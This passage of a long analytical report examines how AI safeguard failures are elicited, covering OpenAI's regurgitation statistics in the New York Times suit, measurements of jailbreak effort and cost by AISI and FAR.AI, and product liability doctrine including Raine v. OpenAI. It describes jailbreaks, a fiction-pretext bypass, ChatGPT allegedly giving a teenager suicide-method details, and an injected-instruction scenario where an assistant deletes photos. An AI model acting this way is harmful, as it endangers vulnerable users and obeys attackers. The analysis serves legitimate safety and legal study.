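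The substitutions matter less than the deletions for the overall regurgitation rate. Even at the publishers' higher figure of two million substitutions, the missing conversations would have needed a rate about 11 times that of the others for the original sample to have contained 48 reproductions instead of 24. That is possible, but the overall rate would still be only one in 417,000 conversations. The substitutions could do more damage to claims about fetched pages, because they may have disproportionately removed conversations involving those pages.

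Redaction made the sample harder to search. OpenAI first produced it in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived a week before fact discovery ended. The publishers say it still concealed some of their names and web domains, which would cause searches for their articles to miss some cases.

OpenAI built a filter to block regurgitation, so conversations held after it came into use may understate how much regurgitation earlier users saw. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

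So far the older logs don't seem to show a much higher rate. OpenAI counts 68 alleged regurgitations in the two sides' opening expert reports, across 108 million conversations, which matches the 20 million newer and 88 million older logs combined. Even if all 68 came from the older logs, their rate would be about 0.00008%, lower than the 0.00012% in the newer sample. Later searches may have added cases. OpenAI also called the older datasets unrepresentative when it was resisting their production, and they contain no conversations with fetched web pages. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that the filter turned a common failure into a rare one.

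The most serious allegation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. In May 2025 it said it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The News Plaintiffs say its witness later admitted that it could, and that by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million conversations with the users' identities removed. They describe an internal program, Project Giraffe, that built tools to study regurgitation. If they are right, OpenAI may have had its own measurements of regurgitation in ordinary use long before its expert counted 24 cases. Most of the details are redacted in the public filing.

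Wang has found that OpenAI's lawyers obstructed that witness's first deposition, but she has not decided whether OpenAI deliberately skewed the sample. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also said the motion rested on routine discovery practices, according to Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

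The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. They also want the court to find, and tell the jury, that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. Barring the sample would leave it uncertain how often ChatGPT regurgitates text in ordinary use. The finding would settle that question against OpenAI as a penalty, without anyone having measured a high rate, so a regulator or rival should not later cite it as evidence of how often ChatGPT copies.

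### Which claims depend on the rate

The claim that OpenAI copied articles to train its models doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT reproduces them. Adding a newspaper's archive to a training set requires copying it, even if ChatGPT never repeats a word, and a single regurgitated article can help prove that OpenAI did so.

The rate matters more to OpenAI's fair use defense. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't replace the articles in the market if it hardly ever shows their text to users. It compares the 4.4% that the publishers' experts extracted with the 16% that plaintiffs' experts extracted from a book in the Google Books case, which Google won on fair use in 2015. The comparison helps OpenAI, but 4.4% is an average, so it doesn't rule out that some articles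 were extracted almost in full.

How rarely ChatGPT copies articles has no bearing on whether an individual output infringes. OpenAI accepts that a claim over any particular output would need its own infringement analysis. A 43-word passage might be too small a part of an article to infringe, but that would be because of its length and content, not because the other 833,000 conversations contained no copied text. The publishers also want statutory damages for each article, so the total may depend more on the number of different articles copied than on the number of conversations.

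The rate of regurgitation has some bearing on the claim that OpenAI removed bylines and copyright notices when it prepared its training data. The publishers must show that OpenAI had reason to know that removing them would help or hide infringement. They argue in part that readers of regurgitated text would not know where it came from. OpenAI answers that regurgitation hardly ever happens, and that in 63 of the 68 alleged cases the source would have been obvious to the user. The second argument would hold even if regurgitation were common.

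The publishers also make arguments that do not depend on regurgitation. They say that ChatGPT answers questions readers used to bring to news sites, and that cheap machine-written articles dilute the market for real ones. OpenAI disputes the harm and says copyright does not protect the facts in a news story. The 24 reproductions do not help decide that dispute, or whether ChatGPT may legally copy pages without showing them to the user when it searches the web.

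Doubt over the logs has already changed what the publishers are asking for. Their September motion seeks judgment on ChatGPT-style outputs and fetched pages against Microsoft only, because they consider those claims against OpenAI unripe until the court rules on sanctions, PPC Land reported. No ruling on sanctions has been reported. As of November 2, Stein had not decided the summary judgment motions either, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

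## How much effort the failure took

OpenAI alleged that The New York Times needed tens of thousands of attempts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. That number, even if accurate, doesn't show that the task was hard, because a script can send 30,000 prompts overnight, while a person typing one a minute would need about three months of working days. Attack effort therefore includes time, skill, money and special access as well as the number of attempts.

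Effort matters because it limits who can cause the failure. Many people will cause a failure that takes anyone a minute, some of them by accident, while very few will cause one that takes an expert several weeks. But those few may be the people it is most important to stop. Whether a failure should count for less because it took more effort therefore depends on whom the safeguard is meant to stop. Makers of medicine bottles and safes settled a similar question long ago, since neither product can keep everyone out forever.

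### Medicine bottles and safes

US rules require child-resistant packaging for aspirin, turpentine and many other household substances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* defines it as packaging that is "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time. The definition expressly allows packaging that some children can open.

The test starts with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. A tester hands each child a package and asks the child to open it. After five minutes the tester demonstrates how to open it, and the child gets another five. To meet the standard, at least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes. The package passes with the first 50 children if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five open it over the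 full ten. It fails if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes, or 15 or more over the full ten. If the result falls in between, more groups of 50 are tested, up to 200 children in total. A package tested on 200 children can pass even if 40 of them open it, so a film of one child opening a package is almost no evidence of whether it meets the standard.

The demonstration is the part of the test most relevant to AI, because it measures how well the package keeps children out after they have been shown how to open it. The rules also account for severity. For pills sealed in individual pockets, the package fails with a child only if the child gets into enough of them to seriously harm a 25-pound child, or more than eight, whichever number is lower.

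At least 90% of adults must also be able to open the package within five minutes and, if it recloses, secure a second one within a minute, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*. The commission made this test harder in 1995 by replacing a panel of 18- to 45-year-olds with one of 100 people aged 50 to 70.

AI developers face the same trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity group. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra's figures would meet the packaging standards of 80% and 90%, but a standard that is adequate for aspirin is probably far too low for biological weapons. The packaging test also gives a child only ten minutes,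 while an attacker can reword a refused request and try again.

Burglary ratings for safes are based on attacks by experts rather than ordinary people. American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide* explains that two skilled testers get 15 minutes for the TL-15 rating to open the door or cut a hole of at least six square inches. The clock runs only while their tools are working on the safe. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, notes that testers for the 30-minute rating have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand to study it. UL (2009) listed classes of up to 60 minutes against torches, explosives and tools. Each rating means only that a safe will hold for a stated time against a stated kind of attack.

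### Scoring an invented failure

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, scores effort in points. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists the five factors scored: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (roughly, access to the product) and equipment. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry body for secure devices, gives the ranges for the first four.

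Suppose a chemist and a jailbreak specialist spend three days getting a public chatbot to give usable instructions for making a poison. They use ordinary accounts, a laptop and published information. They then post their method online, and a novice takes two days to adapt it to another poison.

| Factor | Points available | First discovery | Repetition by the novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 | 1 |
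| Expertise | 0 (layperson) to 8 (multiple experts) | 8 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 for ordinary equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 1 |

The discovery scores 9 out of a possible 48 on the first four factors, nearly all of it for expertise. It would have scored 20 if the team had needed critical secrets about the chatbot's filters, or 27 if they had instead needed more than six months. The points are conventions, so a score of 20 does not mean an attack is twice as hard as one that scores 10. Scoring is useful mainly because it requires a tester to disclose all five factors, whereas a statement like "It took us three days" discloses only the time.

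### How long the safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the best-known measurements of this effort. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a rise from minutes to several hours. AISI also found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

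A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

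OpenAI reported in its July system card for GPT-5.6 that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, and AISI expected further testing to find more like them. AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the program monitoring the conversations, and instant feedback on what the filters had flagged, none of which real attackers would have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that similar access, to its classifiers' scores, helped government testers find weaknesses faster.

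An outsider would probably need longer than AISI did, but nobody has measured how much longer. The reported hours also don't include the testers' earlier practice. OpenAI notes that its regular private testers do not start from scratch with each new model, and the same is presumably true of AISI's. "Six hours" could also mean one person's working time or a whole team's, unlike the 15 minutes used in testing a safe, which are precisely defined.

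FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, using software that recombines known jailbreak techniques. It then calculated what an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

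AISI's experts had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in hours, so the two results look inconsistent. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI had patched the jailbreaks AISI reported. FAR.AI also simulated a low-effort attacker working through a fixed stock of techniques, and it says that for some models real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. Its prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They therefore don't show what a criminal would pay, but they are useful for ranking the four models because all four faced the same attacks.

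OpenAI's own automated search shows that spending can be a poor measure of skill. The company used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialized AI chip) to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, that computing would cost over $700,000. The best attack it found completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks against the initial safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

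GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better. Four private teams with some inside access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to get past OpenAI's policies while leaving the model able to do the forbidden work well. The teams may still have found jailbreaks that fell short of those criteria. OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. The company says it has put fixes in place.

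The effort needed to jailbreak a model also varies by provider and by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of AISI's red team said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. He added that developers protect some subjects much more heavily than others, so a model with impressive test results can still produce toxic text that people quickly post on social media. Such a post is fair evidence about toxic text but weak evidence about how the model handles requests for weapons.

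### Which jailbreaks count

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Jailbreaks are hard to handle this way, because developers expect some to exist and disagree with testers about which ones matter. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, even though the companies can usually fix the ones they know about. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests for jailbreaks.

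OpenAI gives priority to universal jailbreaks because, it argues, a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That is true only if a refusal forces the attacker to start again. If an attack takes 50 steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each, only about one attempt in 194 will succeed without a refusal. But if the attacker can retry just the step that failed, the attack takes about 56 tries in total across the 50 steps. Suspending accounts after repeated violations makes it harder to keep retrying, so OpenAI's argument depends on how well it enforces its bans.

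By September OpenAI had qualified this position. For GPT-6 Astra, it still prioritized reusable attacks but also counted a jailbreak that works on only one task if that task is an important step toward severe harm.

SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 sort hacking-related activity into four categories (prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign), with a different response to each. Anthropic said it expected to block high-risk dual-use work, including legitimate security testing, until it had better ways to limit access to trustworthy users. An answer that would be appropriate for a vetted professional is therefore a safeguard failure if an unvetted user gets it.

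Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, a hacker announced that he had jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A developer can make its safeguards look stronger by setting a high threshold for a "real" jailbreak, and a tester can make them look weaker by setting a low one. Any figure for effort should therefore come with the definition of success used.

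### When the second attack is cheap

The main objection to giving a developer credit for the effort an attack took is that only the first attacker has to make that effort. For Common Criteria evaluations of smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) instructs evaluators to score finding an attack separately from carrying it out, partly because someone may publish a script that later attackers can use. Evaluators then add the two scores, since the complete attack includes both phases.

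Adding the points for discovering an attack and for repeating it makes sense when certifying a card that nobody has broken yet, but is misleading once the method is public. In the invented case, the total is 10 points, but the attack scores only 1 for the next novice who repeats it.

Automation can also reduce the human effort needed to discover a failure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes another AISI test, in which a model at first declined to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The team's software then sent it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe, so a count of those attempts would greatly exaggerate the human work.

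The objection is weaker where the developer can fix the flaw. GlobalPlatform makes this point about devices, noting that smartcards are often hard to update, while connected products often get regular patches. A company can easily patch a chatbot on its own servers, but it cannot change copies of a model that people have downloaded.

Known attacks become less effective over time. OpenAI tested its models, without their outer filters, on jailbreaks that automated attackers had written against earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the most severe biological requests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. But users of the older model remained exposed to those attacks unless the outer filters caught them. Companies may also leave known attacks unfixed. The Grok prompt injection that leaked users' chats still worked two months after xAI learned of it. For a published attack, the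 effort needed to repeat it and the time until it is fixed therefore matter more than the effort it took to discover.

### Whose effort to measure

The tester's effort is evidence of how much effort a person who wanted the harmful result would need. If the tester used only what that person could get, the tester's effort is an upper limit, since somebody may find an easier way. If the tester had inside information, someone without it might need more effort, so the tester should repeat the attack from an ordinary account before drawing conclusions about the public.

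The relevant person depends on the failure. For sexual role-play with minors, it is a teenager with a phone, so the Meta employee's "few prompts" are strong evidence of risk, while a failure that takes an expert weeks to produce is weak evidence. For a leaked password, it is a criminal who can copy a published attack. For a weapon that could kill many people, it is a determined group with some money and training. Which of these people a developer should have foreseen is also a legal question.

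How much protection the required effort gives depends on how severe the failure is. A cost of $14,000 would deter nearly every curious user, which nearly solves the problem if the result is an insulting joke. It helps much less when one success is enough to cause serious harm, as with instructions for a weapon, because a terrorist group might well find the money.

High effort is therefore no defense when a single success could be catastrophic and someone likely to want that outcome has the means to carry out the attack. It may still help, because a long attack gives the developer more chances to notice and close the account. A developer that relies on this has to show that it detects such attacks before they succeed.

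## When a failure under misuse is a product defect

Under product liability law, a maker may have to pay when a defect in its product injures someone. A defect is a property that makes the product less safe than the law requires, so a product can fail without being defective. Long before chatbots existed, courts were deciding whether makers should have expected misuses such as climbing on chairs or taking the guards off machines.

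In the United States, product defect law is mostly state law and varies by state. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized it in 1998 in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The Restatement is not binding by itself, but many courts follow it.

### Manufacturing, design and warnings

Section 2 of the Restatement divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in the neck of a bottle. The maker is liable however careful it was. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be a server on which an engineer had mistakenly left the safety filter off.

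A jailbroken answer is harder to classify. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and an answer that breaks them arguably departs from the intended design. But treating it that way would make a developer liable for every broken rule, including one the model broke only after weeks of attack by experts. Every copy of the model also has the same weakness, so it looks more like a design problem.

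A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe. The same test, applied to instructions and warnings, defines a warning defect. According to the Restatement's comments, a maker that can reasonably design out a danger should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. A notice under the chat box that the AI can make mistakes would not excuse the lack of an inexpensive safeguard.

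Warnings do not stop a jailbreaker, who wants the forbidden output. They are more useful against prompt injection, because a user who knows that an assistant may obey text hidden in an email can choose not to give the assistant access to their inbox.

### Two tests for a design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which is usually judged by comparing it with a safer alternative. The Restatement adopts the risk-utility test for most designs and treats consumer expectations as one factor in it.

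California lets plaintiffs use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of its supreme court, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases that people can judge from everyday experience.

That limit matters for elicited failures. Most parents have a firm view on whether a chatbot should explain suicide methods to a distressed child, but hardly anyone has a view on how many hours its safeguards should withstand a team of government experts. A failure of the second kind will therefore usually be judged by weighing risk against utility.

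A company's advertising can raise expectations of its product. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over unfounded claims of safety. They also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). An easy jailbreak is good evidence against a safety claim, even if it would not prove a design defect.

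### What a safeguard is worth

An invented example shows how the risk-utility test works. A safeguard would cost a developer $4 million a year. Without it, ordinary users encounter a certain failure in 2 of every million conversations, or 1,000 times a year across the product's 500 million conversations. If 1 in 100 of these failures leads to an injury valued at $1 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year, which is more than the safeguard would cost.

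A safeguard that prevented all of this would be worth $6 million more than it cost, and one that prevented 40% would break even. But safeguards also block harmless requests. If the first safeguard wrongly interrupted 1 conversation in 1,000, or 500,000 a year, a loss to the user of $12 per interruption would cancel the $6 million gain. The actual loss would be smaller than $12 for someone waiting for a joke and much larger for a doctor who needs an urgent answer.

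The result depends heavily on the ordinary-use rate. With everything else unchanged, a fully effective safeguard pays for itself at any rate above 0.8 per million. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3.75 million independent conversations without a failure to show that its rate was below that.

Now suppose the failure takes a determined tester weeks to reach. The expected harm to ordinary users is practically zero, so spending the $4 million to prevent an insulting joke would be a waste. But if the output would help someone build a weapon, the tester's work shows what a criminal could do. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of $10 billion in damage is also an expected harm of $10 million, which justifies the safeguard just as well. But nobody knows such a probability precisely, and at 1 in 10,000 the safeguard would cost four times what it saved.

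A product liability suit also requires an injury. A tester who extracts a dangerous recipe and does nothing with it has not been injured and generally has no claim. The transcript may still help someone else's case or interest a regulator.

### Misuse, alteration and tampering

The Restatement's comment on misuse covers conduct by users and others after the sale, including changes they make to the product. Such conduct can bear on whether the product was defective, what caused the injury, and how to divide responsibility.

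Makers do not have to design against every conceivable abuse. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a student climbs the back of a chair to reach a high shelf, and the chair tips over. The maker is not liable, because the misuse was too unreasonable to design against. Such misuse is easy to foresee, so the result depends on what the maker owed rather than on what it could have predicted.

Developers' best precedent may be *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, which New York's highest court decided in 1980. An employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a 17-year-old worker injured his hand. The court ruled for the manufacturer, holding that it had no duty to design a product "impossible to abuse or one whose safety features may not be circumvented".

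The closest AI equivalent to altering a product is downloading an open model and retraining it to stop refusing. A jailbreaker, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged and only types prompts into the interface the company provided. A developer could fairly reply that jailbreaking also circumvents a safety feature. But a rule that safeguards need not be unbeatable doesn't specify how good they have to be.

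The same court held in 1998, in *Liriano v. Hobart*, that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about an alteration to its product even if it had no duty to design against it. A grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. A federal jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to the manufacturer and 95% to the store, and a second trial assigned a third to the employee. Courts usually reduce an award by the plaintiff's share of the fault, though in some states a large enough share bars the claim.

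Tampering by a stranger is a different problem, because the victim has done nothing wrong. In 1986 Diane Elsroth died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal judge in New York ruled for the manufacturer without a trial. The package had three tamper-resistant features, and no practical package could keep out every determined tamperer. Poisoned Tylenol had killed seven people around Chicago in 1982, so Johnson & Johnson had reason to expect tampering, but it won because its precautions were reasonable.

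Prompt injection resembles *Elsroth* in that the victim is innocent and the attacker may never be found. The decision suggests that the victim's innocence does not by itself make the developer liable. It also suggests that the developer would need to show it took reasonable precautions, which would be harder if it had left a known hole open, as xAI did with Grok.

A claim can fail for lack of causation even when the product was defective. If a jailbroken chatbot gives a poisoner a method that he had already found in a library book, the safeguard failed, but its failure may have made no difference to the victim.

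### Whether a chatbot is a product

All of this applies only if a chatbot is a product. The Restatement defines products as tangible goods, plus other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way, and courts have disagreed about whether software qualifies.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used the companion app Character.AI. The suit included product liability and negligence claims, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. She ruled before any evidence was heard, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the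 app was defective.

Conway's distinction matters to anyone with a damning transcript, because a transcript contains only words. To use one in a product claim, a plaintiff has to connect the words to something in the design, such as a missing age check or a filter that stopped working in long conversations.

Courts made similar distinctions in the social media cases. In October 2023 a Los Angeles judge dismissed the product liability claims against several platforms but allowed a negligence claim against all of them, as the same court recalled in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). The federal court handling the parallel cases assessed the platforms feature by feature, and its November 2023 *Order granting and denying in part* let some product claims go ahead, including claims over parental controls and age verification. A California plaintiff whose product liability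 claim fails may therefore still win by proving negligence.

A product liability claim can depend on the kind of harm as much as the kind of product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a federal decision that dismissed claims of addiction to a platform because New York law requires a physical injury. A chatbot user with delusions but no bodily injury could face the same obstacle in New York.

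### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to confide in it, and received detailed information about suicide methods and an offer to help write a suicide note. He was not testing the model to elicit a failure, but OpenAI's defense resembles the one that companies use against testers.

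The Raines claim that GPT-4o's design was defective under both of California's tests. They say OpenAI gave the model contradictory rules, telling it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant. They say its memory, humanlike manner and flattery encouraged dependence. They also say OpenAI could end harmful conversations automatically, and did so for requests about copyrighted material but not for conversations about suicide.

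That last claim is probably the strongest under the risk-utility test, because it is hard to call an alternative impractical when the company already uses it. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that this triggered no intervention. They also say it scored his final photograph, of a noose, at 0% for self-harm risk, so a cutoff based on single messages would have missed the most urgent one. It is also not obvious that ending the conversation with a suicidal teenager is safer than continuing to direct him to help. OpenAI's stated approach is to calm such conversations and guide people toward support.

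In their complaint, the Raines also attack OpenAI's testing. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% in single-prompt tests but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in multi-turn conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested the model in the wrong conditions, which is a serious point about a product that people talk to for hours. But the newer test may also have used harder prompts, so conversation length may explain only part of the drop.

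In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI blamed any harm, at least in part, on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It argued that he had tried to get around its guardrails and had ignored warnings, and that others had failed to respond to his distress. It also invoked Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from many claims over other people's content. Whether that law covers text written by a chatbot is unsettled.

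The filing also contained facts that help OpenAI on causation. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted his chats selectively. A plaintiff's choice of extracts deserves the same suspicion as a tester's, and the full transcripts should settle whether the quotations were selective.

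Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, found it amazing that OpenAI had accused Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". He also said the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, a commentary on the complaint, says Adam "routinely jailbroke" the model by claiming that his questions were for fiction. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT had offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. When it next hesitated, he told it he was building a character, and it answered. If that is accurate, Adam got around the safeguards with one sentence, using an idea the product had given him.

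A teenager telling a small lie to get past a rule is highly foreseeable misuse, so "unforeseeable" is the weakest part of OpenAI's answer. Its causation arguments are considerably stronger. Either side could use the 100 referrals, because they show that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him toward help, but also that it repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

No court had ruled on any of this in the orders issued by August 2026. In February a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others, over the Raines' objection, and paused challenges to the complaints until a trial judge was assigned (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

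### What terms of use can settle

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. They also forbid users from bypassing ChatGPT's protective measures or using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI says Adam broke these rules, and perhaps he did. But companies seldom ban things they haven't thought of, so the ban on bypassing safeguards is fairly good evidence that OpenAI expected users to try.

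Whether a developer should have expected a misuse can depend on how precisely one describes it. Every developer expects jailbreaks in general, but may have had no reason to expect a particular one that took experts weeks to invent. OpenAI relies on a narrow description in another case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That is a sensible answer to a claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody about him, but it helps less against a design claim, where the question is whether the developer should have expected that kind of use from somebody.

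OpenAI also cites a clause under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". Under Section 18 of the Restatement, such clauses have no effect on claims that a new product injured someone. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, and a contract cannot bind someone who never agreed to it. In one federal suit, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself alleges that ChatGPT contributed to both deaths. Any terms he accepted could not bind his mother. A judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

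Terms of use can still show what a user knew, which bears on his share of the fault. They matter more when the company enforces them, and a requirement of parental consent means little if nobody checks. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16.

The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would write some of this into federal law. As introduced, it would classify AI systems as products, allow federal product liability suits against their developers, and stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unfairly. A business that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Courts would still have to decide which misuses a developer should have foreseen. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends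 on January 3, 2027.

### The EU's new rules

European Union Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers AI systems that people use over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, a major update after that date would probably bring an older chatbot under it.

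The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so a developer might argue that a harmful answer is only information. A claim about the safeguard that should have stopped the answer would avoid much of that difficulty, as it did under Conway's ruling in Florida.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the users it is meant for, its ability to learn after release, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The preamble extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behavior of children. It also states that listing a defective product's dangers does not make it safe.

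The biggest difference from American law concerns third parties. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a family's AI assistant reads them and deletes all their photographs. If the assistant was defective, its developer owes the family full compensation, even though the attacker also caused the loss. In many American states, a jury could hold the developer liable for only a share of the loss, as in *Liriano*. The family must still show a defect, and they might fail if the developer's defenses were as good as Johnson & Johnson's packaging. A user's own fault can reduce or cancel the award, so someone who jailbroke a chatbot and hurt himself with the result could recover little or nothing.

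The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or to data not used professionally. An insult or a leaked secret is not enough by itself to support a claim. Developers cannot exclude liability by contract. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses, which helps injured people who have a transcript but no access to the company's logs.

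Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The country's courts would apply its existing law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they could.

### "It was provoked, so it is no defect"

This defense skips several steps. With the missing ones added, it goes like this:

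1. Somebody deliberately provoked the failure.
2. Only people who set out to provoke it will ever run into it.
3. The developer had no reason to expect such people, or no reasonable safeguard would have stopped them.
4. So the failure does not show a defect in the design.

A carmaker cannot dismiss a crash test just because the laboratory drove the car into the wall on purpose. Similarly, if someone deliberately provoked an AI system into failing, that explains how they found the weakness, but not who else will find it.

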